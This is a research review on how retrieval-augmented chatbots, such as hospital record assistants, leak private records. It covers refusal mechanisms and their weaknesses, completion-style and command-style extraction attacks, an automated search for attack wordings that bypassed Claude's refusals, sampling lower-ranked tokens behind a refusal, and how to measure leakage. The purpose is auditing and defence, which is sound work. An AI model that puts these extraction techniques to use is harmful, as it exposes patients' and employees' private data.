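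To test whether harmfulness and refusal were separate signals, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm. The correct answer was "Certainly" for a harmful prompt and "No" for a harmless one, so recognising harm and refusing now called for opposite answers. Pushing a harmless prompt's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In a separate analysis of jailbreaks, they measured whether a prompt's activations were closer to those of harmful or harmless prompts, and to those of refused or accepted prompts. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally weakened the refusal signal, and in some cases the harm signal remained. Persuasion attacks sometimes reduced the harm signal.

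Deng and colleagues ran a similar test on their safety heads and got different results in the two models. In LLaMA-2, switching the heads off cut the share of AdvBench instructions that the model identified as harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%, which suggests that the heads help it recognise harm. In Qwen2.5, switching them off left the share at 97.1%. Amplifying them fivefold lowered it to 44.6%, apparently because the model was then so inclined to refuse that it answered "No" even to harmful prompts. A remedy designed around one model's safety heads could therefore address the wrong failure in another.

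The strongest recent evidence that models can recognize a harmful request without refusing it comes from models that can use tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful tasks with and without tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the tasks in plain conversation, 55.1% when it could see the tools but was told to answer in prose, and 9.6% when it was told to use the tools. The refusal rate of the newer Gemma-4-12B fell less, from 93.5% to 87.1% and then 78.0%.

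The models' activations still carried information about harm when tools were involved. A direction learned from ordinary conversation could separate harmful from harmless tool prompts, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91 depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. At the same level of this harm signal, the models refused less often with tools than in ordinary conversation. The prompt wording and scoring method differed between the two settings, which may explain part of the gap. A smaller test on the disclosure of private information, the closest of these tests to an attack on a record store, showed a similar pattern. Assistants that search hospital documents with tools, such as LLENS, may have the same weakness.

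For private records, though, it seems at least as likely that the model fails to recognize the harm. A request for instructions to make a weapon is openly dangerous, but half a discharge letter sent by a curious colleague contains nothing dangerous, and the model may not know who is permitted to read the record. Reblitz-Richardson's work on OLMo-3 is consistent with this explanation. He swapped parts of the activations between matched requests and found that refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm and little to the model's wider representation of right and wrong. Such a model could represent snooping in a patient's chart as wrong and still not refuse. The experiment used 42 pairs of requests, and Llama-3.1-8B did respond to broader moral content in a comparison with other models, so the finding cannot yet be treated as a general rule.

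### The first words of the reply

Qi and colleagues proposed a different weakness, shallow safety alignment, in which safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. They compared the next-token probabilities of chat models with those of their base models at each position in a harmful answer, and found large differences at the start and much smaller ones further on. This is partly because people who write example replies do not normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Also, once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings that further training could penalise. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer, the rate at which the chat models then produced harmful content rose from near zero to over 50%.

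Shallow alignment may explain why a model doesn't stop once it has begun to continue a text, but it does not explain why the model begins. Refusal training has most effect on the first words of a reply, and the model still chooses those words after a completion-style fragment. However, a discharge letter usually opens with a salutation and the dates of the stay, so the trained resistance to unsafe content may have faded by the time the model reaches the diagnosis.

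Later studies suggest that this weakness is not inevitable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful reply gets longer, even though the model keeps writing. The signal shows up clearly only when researchers insert the markers that normally open an assistant's turn. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the standard order of training examples, which raised the average suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. How quickly resistance fades therefore depends partly on training.

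Fine-tuning by the operator can also weaken refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. The first few tokens of the model's responses changed most. They also cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety behaviour. A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own letters would be training it to continue the kind of text an attacker would supply, so it would be sensible to retest refusals afterwards.

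### Following an implied instruction

A simpler explanation is that the model does what the user seems to want, since the most helpful reply to an unfinished letter is usually the rest of it. If so, the leak comes partly from instruction tuning, and a model that follows instructions better might leak more.

The multiple-choice experiment fits both this account and the idea of competing heads. Epifantsev and colleagues switched off ten heads that promote the answer letters in Llama-3.1-8B. The probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads had almost no effect. This is some evidence of competition, but the probability remained far below the roughly 0.5 measured without the instruction to answer with a letter. In Qwen3-8B, the refusals did not return at all. Most of the effect could simply come from the model following that instruction.

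If continuation heads were responsible for instruction-following, steering against them should lower IFEval scores more than steering with random heads. In Qwen2.5, scores fell by 10.9 points with the identified heads and 7.4 with random ones. In LLaMA-2, they fell by 1.8 and 2.8. These results don't clearly support the idea, but the test is rough because the method also changes the safety heads.

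The position of the suffix in the tests by Deng and colleagues is more informative. When the suffix was in the user's turn, where it could act as an implied instruction to carry on, the models usually refused. It worked when it was already part of the reply, where there was no longer a request to obey. Implied instructions therefore explain that attack poorly. They explain much better why a model continues half a letter that an ordinary user pastes in, because the model has learned to look for instructions in the user's turn.

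### An experiment on private records

None of these studies put another person's record in the context and compared the model's responses to a question about the record and to a fragment of it. Such an experiment could use invented patients with details no model could guess, and an open-weight model whose activations researchers can read. The same record should be in the context every time, so that differences in retrieval cannot affect the result. The system instructions would state whether the current user may see the record.

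Researchers must include users who are entitled to the record, because otherwise a model that refuses everyone would appear safe. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates still cannot distinguish a model that has lost track of the harm from one that has recognized it and failed to act, and that these faults call for opposite repairs. Researchers would therefore also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell protected records from permitted ones when the user asks a direct question, and then apply it to fragments. They should also check that changing the signal the probe reads changes the reply, because a probe can pick up a pattern that the model does not use. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* withdrew its own attempt at such a measurement, partly because it lacked this kind of check.

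If the probe works on questions but finds little on fragments, the model is probably failing to detect that the record is protected. If the signal is equally strong for both and the model still completes the fragment, the model is detecting that the record is protected but failing to refuse. To test for shallow alignment, the researchers would write the first few words of some replies themselves. A model with this weakness would often refuse when it generated its own opening, but would rarely stop after being given a harmless one.

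To test whether the model reads the fragment as an implied instruction, researchers could give it the same fragment with a different task, such as counting the spelling mistakes. If the leaks disappear, the model had been treating the fragment as a request to finish it. If the reply still contains protected details, it becomes more plausible that the model tends to continue the text regardless of the request. Researchers could then look for attention heads that help the model finish ordinary letters and see whether damping them reduces the leaks. They would need to repeat these tests on several models, including some that use tools to search for records.

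## How an output can be partly invented and still be a leak

When a chatbot completes someone else's discharge letter, the result usually mixes details from the retrieved notes with details the model invents to fill the gaps. Some details may also come from text the model memorised in training. The reader can't tell from the wording which details came from which source.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital employee has no right to see the record of a patient named Nora Whitlock. The employee types the letterhead, Whitlock's name and a standard first sentence, and the chatbot writes the rest of the letter. The table compares the finished letter with her true record on five details that the employee did not know.

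| Detail | True record | Chatbot's letter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 14 March | 14 March | Right |
| Diagnosis | Bipolar disorder | Bipolar disorder | Right |
| Medication | Lithium carbonate | Lithium carbonate | Right |
| Daily dose | 800 mg | 600 mg | Wrong |
| Emergency contact | Her sister | None given | Missing |

A privacy officer who compares the two documents only as a whole will find that they differ and might close the case as a hallucination (content the model invented), even though the employee has learned a stranger's psychiatric diagnosis.

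### Why the model fills the gaps

Retrieved text makes its own words more likely in the reply, so a note containing "bipolar disorder" will usually give the letter the right diagnosis. But a note might mention lithium while the dose is in a chunk that the retriever did not fetch. Discharge letters nearly always state a number of milligrams after a drug's name, so the model might assign 600 mg a probability of 0.35, 800 mg 0.25 and 400 mg 0.20. "Dose not recorded" would be accurate, but it gets a low probability because few letters contain that phrase. The software picks 600 mg, and any later sentence about adjusting the dose will be based on that number.

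Gaps like this are common because one patient's information may be spread over more documents than the retriever fetches. The retrieved chunks may also belong to several patients, so the model can attach one patient's telephone number to another patient's name. The number is wrong for the person in the letter, but it is still a real number from the record store. The user's fragment can also introduce errors. If the employee guesses the wrong ward in the opening lines, the model may repeat it, and the employee may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

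In tests of earlier attacks, replies mixed stored content with other material. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, reproduced two of these attacks with ten queries each on medical dialogues and on company emails, and found that stored content made up only a small part of the replies. Zhou, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting the Shadows*, noticed that under a different attack the models first copied the retrieved documents and then added material that the documents did not contain. These attacks relied largely on commands to disclose. A completion-style prompt probably produces more invention, because a letter needs certain parts even when the record does not supply them, but neither study tested this.

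### What has to appear in the output

Arzanipour and colleagues offer a formal definition of verbatim leakage. If $S$ is the sensitive part of the record store and $y$ is the reply, leakage occurs when

$$\exists\, s \in S \ \text{ such that } \ s \subseteq y$$

A reply is a leak if some sensitive item $s$ appears in it, so the result depends on the size of $s$. The store is a set of documents and $S$ is a subset of it, so on a literal reading $s$ is a whole document. Nora Whitlock's letter then doesn't count as a leak, because one digit of the dose is wrong. The paper's explanation in words is looser and describes a leak as the model emitting part of the sensitive content. If $s$ is a single field, the diagnosis alone makes the reply a leak, even with the wrong dose.

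A softer test counts an attack as successful when the similarity between the reply and a retrieved document reaches a threshold. This tolerates small errors. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* warns that counting every imperfect copy as a failure would underestimate the leakage. However, similarity is a poor measure of whether the sensitive part leaked. Two letters from the same hospital about different patients share most of their wording, so a reply with no real details could score highly, while a long reply with one real diagnosis in it could score low.

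*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reduces the problem by pairing parts of the output with retrieved items, then scoring shared wording and shared meaning separately. This helps locate copied passages, but a pair can score high even when the critical word is wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe", which a common similarity measure scores as close. A positive and a negative HIV test result would cause the same problem.

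A field-level definition has the opposite weakness, because short values turn up by accident. If $s$ is "female", half of all invented letters will contain it. The definition therefore also needs a condition about origin. Bodea and colleagues include one when they describe leakage as the exposure of sensitive information originating from the data stored in the system. Let $F(q,u)$ be the field values that query $q$ brings into the context and user $u$ may not see. The reply $y$ is a leak if

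$$\exists\, s \in F(q,u) \ \text{ such that } \ s \text{ appears in } y \ \text{ and came from the retrieved record}$$

A protected detail counts as appearing in the output even if it is paraphrased, since "manic depression" discloses the same diagnosis as "bipolar disorder". Details that the user typed do not count, because the user already had them.

An operator can test directly whether the diagnosis came from Nora Whitlock's record. In a copy of the system, the operator runs the prompt several times, changes the diagnosis in the record, and runs the same prompt several more times. If the letters switch to the new diagnosis, the model is taking it from the record. If they still give bipolar disorder, the model got that diagnosis elsewhere.

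### Counting fields

Applied to the five unknown details, three measures give very different pictures of the same letter:

$$\text{exact match} = 0, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{3}{4}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{3}{5}$$

Exact match is 1 only if the letter reproduces the whole record. Precision is the share of the stated details that are right, which the employee can use to judge how far to trust the letter. Recall is the share of the unknown details that the letter gets right, which is closer to what matters to the patient. All three measure agreement with the record, but not how each correct detail came to be in the letter.

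The count should include only what the user did not already know. If the officer also counted the patient's name, which the employee typed, precision would rise to 4/5 and recall to 4/6 without the letter disclosing anything more. The measures also count every field equally. A letter that gets only the diagnosis right has a recall of 1/5, but it may do more damage than one that gets the birthday and the emergency contact right, which has a recall of 2/5.

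The gap between whole-document and partial measures is also wide in real tests. Zhou and colleagues counted an extraction as successful only if every sentence of a retrieved document appeared in the reply, and separately recorded the share of sentences that appeared. On company emails, their attack on Llama-3-8B extracted 13.3% of documents completely but 73.7% of the sentences. On BBC news articles, the figures for GPT-3.5 were 31.7% and 76.6%. The sentence measure probably misses some disclosure, since a sentence with one altered digit no longer matches.

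### How much a match proves

Suppose the officer holds the true record and wants to know whether a matching detail came from it. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at the match, that the chatbot copied the value, and let $c$ be the chance that it would have matched anyway. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{copied} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,c}$$

If the probability of copying before checking for a match, $p$, is 10%, a matching sex raises it only to $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5)$, about 18%, because an invented entry would match half the time. A matching day and month of birth would instead raise it to $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/365)$, about 98%.

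These results rest on several assumptions:

- Copying always reproduces the value correctly.
- An invented letter picks either sex with equal probability, and any of 365 birthdays with equal probability.
- The only alternative to copying is a blind guess, so the value was not in the prompt or in the model's training data.
- The officer compares the letter with one particular patient's record, chosen in advance.

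The last assumption is the easiest to violate. If the officer searches a store of 500 patients for anyone with that birthday, the chance of finding at least one is $1 - (364/365)^{500}$, or about 75%. Replacing 1/365 with 0.75 lowers the 98% to 13%.

Guesses are also often better than chance. In a clinic where six letters in ten have the same diagnosis, a matching diagnosis raises the probability of a leak only from 10% to about 16%. Lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, so once the letter contains that diagnosis, a matching medication is much weaker evidence than it would be alone. An officer who treated all three matching fields as independent evidence would be too confident that the data had leaked.

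The 10% is a placeholder for an estimate based on the officer's other evidence, the best of which is the retrieval log. If the log shows that her note was in the context, $p$ should be far higher than 10%. If the log is complete and shows that none of her records entered the context, the current retrieval cannot explain the match, no matter how unlikely a chance match would be.

The chance of a match can also be measured instead of assumed. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured it for training data by comparing passages a model had seen with similar ones it could not have seen. OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, exactly reproduced the 10-token endings of Wikipedia passages from its training set in 7.54% of cases. It reproduced comparable endings from outside the training set about 24% as often, so roughly a quarter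 of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. An operator could run a similar test on a record store by inventing patient records and adding only half of them to the store. If the chatbot states the right diagnosis equally often for both halves, a right diagnosis is no evidence of copying.

### Comparison with a model that lacks the store

Chen and colleagues put the same queries to a RAG chatbot and a plain language model to find out which sentences of the chatbot's reply came from the store. A sentence with no close counterpart in the plain model's answer was more likely to be stored content, because the plain model offered only general knowledge. They trained a classifier on these differences.

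With Llama-3.1-8B as the model, the classifier found 93.55% of the stored sentences that appeared in replies about medical dialogues, 95.65% for company emails and 80% for a store covering several fields. Searching the medical replies for typical formats, such as telephone numbers, found about 60%. Asking GPT-4o to compare the two sets of answers found 65%. All these percentages are shares of the stored content that had already appeared in a reply, so they are not extraction rates, which would measure how much of the store got out.

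The tests were small, with 30 queries per store and 30% of the resulting data held back for testing. The 93.55% figure matches 29 correct out of 31. People also had to read the retrieved passages to label the data, which an outside attacker could do only on their own system. A sentence that is missing from the plain model's answer could also be invented, such as a made-up dose, rather than taken from a record. Still, the results make it unsafe to rely on invented text to hide the real text around it, because an outsider with a second model can tell the two apart better than by guessing.

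Chen and colleagues exclude any information that both the store and the plain model contain, because they consider it public. That is reasonable for medical facts but doubtful for personal details, because a model can memorise a private telephone number from its training data. *SMA* (2025) treats separating a model's internal knowledge from retrieved content as an auditing problem. It changes parts of the input and measures the effect on the output, much as an operator might change a diagnosis in a test record. It reports 33.94% better accuracy than an earlier method.

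### Details from training memory

A long, distinctive match shows that the model didn't invent the text, but the model may have memorized it in training. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) sets out the standard argument: a model that reproduces a large and unique piece of its training data must have stored it somewhere, and a model on its own can only have stored it in its parameters. A RAG chatbot can also have the text in its context, so a perfect copy could have come from either place.

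To isolate the contribution of the models' memory of their training data, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, gave chatbots a store of Wikipedia passages. A full scan confirmed that the store contained none of the 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 telephone numbers they were looking for. The three models, GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, were all trained on a public collection that includes emails from the energy company Enron. In the main experiment, most conversations began with the first twelve words of a real Enron email, followed by nine short unfinished phrases about contact details. These prompts were completion-style in form but targeted the training data.

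Khaderi and colleagues counted a detail only if it matched the list exactly and was absent from everything in the model's input at that moment. The second condition removed 29 to 53% of the raw matches. Nearly all the removed matches were addresses from the attacker's first message. An audit without this condition would have counted these copied details as memorized.

The remainder depended heavily on how much of the conversation the software kept in context. The table shows the average number of real details disclosed in a ten-turn conversation with retrieval on.

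| Model | History cleared each turn | Full history kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.33 | 1.16 |

Keeping only the previous turn had about the same effect as keeping all ten. Compared with no retrieval, retrieval reduced disclosure by 74 to 83% when the software cleared the history and by 26 to 38% when it kept everything. With a cleared history, most of the reduction came from having more text in the context, since random passages of the same length produced 91 to 99.5% of it.

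That result complicates the earlier test in which an auditor runs the same prompt with retrieval switched off. Without the passages, the model may recall more from training than it did originally, and the auditor could wrongly attribute a detail from the store to training. A fairer control would replace the retrieved passages with harmless ones of the same length and keep the conversation history.

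The study tested base models, which had not been trained to refuse, so the amounts may not apply to a hospital chatbot. Such disclosures also fall outside the definition of a leak used here, because the data did not come from the record store, but they can harm the person concerned just as much.

### Real values behind a refusal

A reply shows only one of the texts that the model could have written. If the most likely first token starts a refusal, the next few most likely tokens may start something else. Zhou and colleagues studied these alternatives by giving models two retrieved documents, a question, a command to repeat the documents or the personal details in them, and examples of how to refuse. Some of the lower-ranked openings led to another refusal or an ordinary answer, while others led the model to reveal the documents' contents.

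In one test, the researchers generated personal details and planted them in the documents, so the models were unlikely to have memorized them in training. Llama-3-8B disclosed none of the details with a single prompt and a complete set in 0.8% of cases with several differently worded prompts. When the researchers followed the lower-ranked tokens, it disclosed a complete set in 53.3% of cases, with email addresses correct in 68.3% and telephone numbers in 69.2%. GPT-3.5 disclosed complete sets in 8.3% of cases with one prompt, 24.2% with several and 58.3% with the lower-ranked tokens.

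The attack requires either the scores of the top-ranked tokens or a way to suppress chosen tokens. Some programming interfaces offer these, but an ordinary chatbot user has neither. However, most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so a lower-ranked opening will occasionally appear without special access. If each attempt has a 2% chance of disclosing the record, 50 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of disclosing it at least once. A single refusal in an audit is therefore weak evidence that a record in the context is safe.

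The same study may help operators tell copied text from invented text. The models' scores followed a different pattern when the models repeated a document than when they composed new sentences, apparently because copying makes the next token more certain. A classifier that used only these scores told the two apart with 88 to 94% accuracy, depending on the model. However, the documents were short, around 200 words each, and the classifier was not tested on distinguishing retrieved text from memorised text, which a model might also produce with high certainty.

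### Two mistaken conclusions

A reply can contain both invented and real details, so a hallucination in it doesn't show that nothing leaked. The wrong dose in Nora Whitlock's letter gives the officer almost no evidence about whether the diagnosis is also wrong. In the main experiment by Khaderi and colleagues, only 18 to 28% of the new strings that looked like email addresses were real Enron addresses, and 21 to 40% of those that looked like telephone numbers were real Enron numbers. The real ones could still be used to contact actual people, and an attacker could find out which numbers were real by dialling them.

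A detail can also look invented because it is out of date. Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, asked ChatGPT for his own phone number and got one he had used for many years but no longer had. It seemed to come from a 2016 public document, which also contained a former address that the chatbot gave him. Someone who checked only whether the number worked might have thought it was invented. An investigator should compare an output with the record as it stood when the chatbot retrieved it, including old versions still in the index.

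A convincing format is no evidence that a value exists, because models learn the formats of addresses, record numbers and telephone numbers very well. Even a value that does exist may be a good guess. With retrieval on and the full history kept, 42 to 54% of the email addresses that Khaderi and colleagues counted could be assembled from words in the model's input or in the same reply, such as a name followed by the company's domain. The effect of the history remained when they removed these addresses. Telephone numbers are harder to guess. Adding four random digits to the correct first six would have produced a real Enron number 4 to 7% of the time, compared with 21 to 41% for the models. Guessing of that kind could explain at most about a fifth of the matches.

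A reply may also contain a real value that has nothing to do with its subject. In June 2025, Meta's assistant on WhatsApp gave a user a private individual's telephone number as the contact for a train company, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). This error alone does not show whether the assistant retrieved the number, reproduced it from training data or generated digits that happened to match someone's number. The intrusion on the number's owner is the same in each case, but the operator needs to know the origin because changing access to the record store would only prevent leaks through retrieval.

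### Harm from the invented part

Invented details can hurt people even when the real ones are public. Magnussen and Böhme describe the case of Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who reports on court cases. Microsoft's Bing Copilot presented him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, and added that it was "unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past has a family". The source material did link his name to the crimes, but the chatbot invented his role in them.

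The operator responded with an output filter that stopped the chatbot from using his name. Magnussen and Böhme regard such filters as a quick fix that doesn't solve the underlying problem, and note that inaccurate personal data may violate a person's rights in many jurisdictions. The GDPR, for example, makes accuracy a basic principle and gives people the right to have incorrect data about them corrected. A hospital or employer therefore can't assume that a false detail falls outside data protection law just because no record contains it.

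Real details also make false ones more believable. Suppose a chatbot completes a personnel letter with an employee's correct start date, department and sick leave, then adds an invented warning for misconduct. A colleague who can confirm the correct details has good reason to believe the warning, and the employee may never learn why people treat her differently. In a hospital, an invented detail can also cause a medical error. If Nora Whitlock's own doctor had asked for the letter, no leak would have occurred, but the invented dose of 600 mg could have gone to her pharmacist.

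An incident report that records only whether data leaked will leave out this second kind of harm. For each detail in the output, the investigator should note whether it matches the patient's record, whether the retrieved passages contained it and whether the user had already supplied it. The hospital can then tell Nora Whitlock that an employee learned her birthday, diagnosis and medication, and tell the employee that the dose was wrong.

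## How much protected data has been extracted in tests and from deployed chatbots

A limited search of the research literature found no test that gave a RAG chatbot the same request as a question, a command and an unfinished text, so it is unclear how completion-style prompts compare with other attacks. Nearly all published extraction figures come from instruction-style prompts, which tell the model to repeat its context. These figures show how much of the stored data can be extracted when the model follows the instruction, and a few smaller comparisons give some idea of how much the prompt's wording matters.

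### Unfinished phrases without a command

Zeng and colleagues came close to running the missing test while looking for the best command for their attack. They kept the part of each query that steers retrieval and changed or removed the command. Without a command, the email queries described earlier were unfinished phrases, and the medical ones were ordinary questions about a disease. The table shows how much each version extracted from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests.

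| Command added to the query | Contact details from emails | Medical cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 42 |
| One word telling the model to repeat | 67 | 29 |
| The same word with "please" | 47 | 43 |
| A short sentence asking for all the context | 107 | 105 |
| A long sentence that also cancels earlier instructions | 25 | 58 |

The unfinished phrases alone extracted 60 contact details, 56% as many as the best command and more than twice as many as the longest one. Refusal training did not stop this model from completing a phrase with someone's stored telephone number.

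Small differences in the table mean little. Adding "please" to the one-word command lowered the number of contact details from 67 to 47 but raised the number of medical cases from 29 to 43, for no obvious reason. Elsewhere in the paper, comparable runs of the best command on the email store extracted between 80 and 152 contact details. Some of these runs changed how randomly the model picked its words. A test that retrieved far fewer emails extracted only 12. The unfinished phrases extracted 60, fewer than any of the comparable runs, so the best command probably did extract more, but we can't tell how much more from a single run without a command.

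The two columns don't show whether unfinished texts extract more than questions, because the tests used different data stores and measures of success. The plain medical questions extracted 40% as much as the best command, against 56% for the unfinished phrases. In the email test, the researchers counted contact details. In the medical test, they counted a case only if the retrieved dialogue named the disease and the model repeated part of that dialogue. A fair test would also have asked for the telephone numbers in a question, but Zeng and colleagues had no reason to do that because they were comparing commands.

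In the same study, the researchers also sent 5,000 unfinished phrases, with no command, to GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small base model. They were testing what it had memorised from the Enron emails in its training data, and whether attaching a record store would change that. From one store, which held a different collection of emails, the model disclosed 20 email addresses, 65 telephone numbers and 66 web addresses.

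That is about three items for every 100 phrases, compared with 24 for every 100 from Llama-2-7B-Chat, assuming that the test of commands used 250 queries, as the main experiments did. The two stores may hold very different numbers of telephone numbers, so these rates don't show that the chat model leaks more. Unfinished phrases extracted stored data from both models, one with refusal training and one without.

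### Prompts aimed at training data

GPT-Neo output far fewer email addresses from its training data when a retrieval store was attached. The 5,000 phrases extracted 245 addresses without retrieval, 2 with a store of Wikipedia articles, and 4 with the store of other emails.

Zeng and colleagues also ran a prefix attack, giving GPT-Neo the first 100 tokens of each of 1,000 training texts. They counted a success when the ROUGE-L score, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, was above 0.5. The attack succeeded 213 times without retrieval and between 33 and 70 times with it, depending on the store. Adding 50 random characters instead of retrieved passages barely reduced the count, to 211.

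Although these prompts resemble completion-style attacks on a record store, the low figures with retrieval measure leakage of training data, so they do not show that RAG protects the store. Attaching a store made the model rely less on its memory, but when the store held personal data, the model disclosed some of that instead. Khaderi and colleagues also found that the protection for training data was weaker when they extended these attacks to ten turns.

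### Fixing the form of the answer

A half-written letter is meant to set the form of the model's reply, and a direct instruction can do the same. Pan and colleagues gave 15 models 81 requests that would breach American or European privacy rules if fulfilled, such as requests for messages that disclose more about a patient than the recipient needs. They normally added an instruction to output only a text template, ready to copy and paste, with no comments. The models failed in 86.46% of cases with this instruction and 84.00% without it, a difference of about 30 replies across the 1,215 combinations of model and request.

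The 86.46% is the rate for plain requests, before the automated attackers had disguised anything. The detailed results show that most of the models complied with these requests, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that its attackers were needed to reach 86%.

This bears on completion-style prompts only indirectly, for three reasons:

- The request was explicit in both versions. A half-written letter leaves it unspoken.
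- Models failed so often without the template instruction that it had at most 16 percentage points in which to make things worse. In the multiple-choice experiment described earlier, where refusals were common to begin with, fixing the form of the answer removed most of them.
- The study tested language models by themselves, so no retriever had to find a record first.

Pan and colleagues first added a system instruction to follow privacy law, which lowered the average failure rate to 66.75%. On the models that had become more careful, they then disguised direct requests for a patient's details as vague ones that left the sensitive item unnamed, for example by asking for a thorough summary. This produced violations at an average rate of 27.0%, the lowest of the four disguises they tried. The highest rate, 49.1%, came from adding a superficial reminder to keep the information confidential,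 which seems to have led the models to treat the request as safe.

### Attacks that order the model to repeat its context

The main experiments by Zeng and colleagues (2024) are now mostly of historical interest, though later studies still use their design. Each test sent 250 queries, and the retriever fetched two documents per query. The email store was built from about 500,000 Enron emails and the medical store from about 200,000 patient-doctor conversations.

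| Model | Contact details from emails | Medical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 107 | 89 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 256 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 205 | 148 |

In the medical test, 183 of 250 queries made GPT-3.5-turbo copy at least 20 tokens from the collection, a success rate of 73%, which shows how easily the model could be made to disclose data. It disclosed 148 cases, only about 0.07% of the conversations in the collection, because 250 queries can reach only a small part of a collection that large.

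The attacks the researchers called "targeted" sought a kind of information, so anyone's telephone number counted. Neither percentage measures the chance of extracting a specific record, which is what would matter to a curious colleague who wants one particular patient's diagnosis.

The copying was not always exact. In one published example, Llama corrected a spelling mistake while repeating an email, but it reproduced the sender's work, home and mobile numbers accurately.

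Retrieving more documents did not help the attacker much in these tests. When the retriever fetched four emails per query instead of one, Llama-2-7B-Chat received 617 different emails, up from 167, but disclosed 110 contact details, down from 140. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models could not handle so much text and copied only parts of it. That limit applied to the models of the time, and it would be unwise to rely on it now.

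### A zero that later became 35%

By 2025, simple commands no longer worked on some commercial models. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) built databases from the Enron emails and the same collection of medical dialogues, and connected them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. The earlier attacks they tried extracted 0% of the data from the chatbot that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while their own attack, SECRET, extracted 35%.

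SECRET still commands the model to repeat the retrieved documents, but it searches automatically for a wording that the model will follow. One language model proposes wordings, another scores the replies, and the scores guide the next proposals. This failed against Claude at first because Claude refused every request, which left the search with no partial successes to build on. The researchers then ran the search on a weaker model and used the best wording it found as the starting point for Claude.

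SECRET also changed how the attack reaches new documents. Earlier attacks mostly used random text to steer the retriever. SECRET uses each document it obtains to look for similar ones, and returns to random text when it stops finding any. The researchers also considered steering each query as far as possible from the documents they already had, but this did even worse than random text because such queries tend to land in parts of the embedding space that contain no documents.

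The earlier 0% therefore applied only to the prompts tested and did not show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could keep the store's contents private. Similarly, an auditor who tries a list of known attacks and extracts nothing has learned little about whether new ones would work. He and colleagues also found that wordings developed against stronger models worked on weaker ones without further adjustment. An attacker could do most of the trial and error on a private copy, where the hospital would not see the failed attempts.

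The 35% is the share of whole documents that came out nearly word for word, so a reply that stated a patient's diagnosis in a new sentence would not have counted. The percentage also depends on the size of the document store. A fixed number of queries reaches a smaller share of a larger store, so the figure cannot be applied to a hospital with millions of notes.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

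Attacks are difficult to compare across papers because each paper uses its own data, models and number of queries. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore re-ran six published attacks on the same systems, with 200 queries per attack. The data stores contained scientific, medical and financial texts and Enron emails. The main tests covered six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-flash, which are among the newest in the studies described here.

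Their main measure compares the number of different passages leaked with the most that the attack could have leaked. If every query retrieves $k$ passages and there are $N$ queries, the maximum is $k \times N$, reached only when each query brings out $k$ passages that no earlier query had found:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{different passages leaked}}{k \times N}$$

With five passages per query, for example, the maximum would be 1,000 passages, and a leakage of 80% would mean 800, whether the store held 2,000 passages or 200,000. The leakage figure therefore does not measure the share of the store that the attack recovered, and it cannot be compared with the 35% for SECRET.

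The table gives the percentage leakage for four of the attacks on the email store, averaged over three versions of the RAG system. Zhang and colleagues generated new queries for the attack from *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* because that attack has no public query set.

| Model | Zeng and colleagues | *Follow My Instruction* | RAG-Thief | Pirates of the RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 72.3 | 69.4 | 44.4 | 88.3 |
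| GPT-5.1 | 69.5 | 36.8 | 3.3 | 83.2 |
| o4-mini | 20.7 | 38.4 | 28.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 10.4 | 35.4 | 64.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.5 | 43.9 | 65.3 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1 | 38.8 | 64.4 | 6.8 |

Every model leaked data under at least one of the four attacks, and no attack was the most effective against every model. GPT-5.1 leaked 69.5% under the attack by Zeng and colleagues but only 3.3% under RAG-Thief, while DeepSeek-V3 leaked practically nothing under the first and 64.4% under the second. Testing with only one of these attacks would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from testing with the other.

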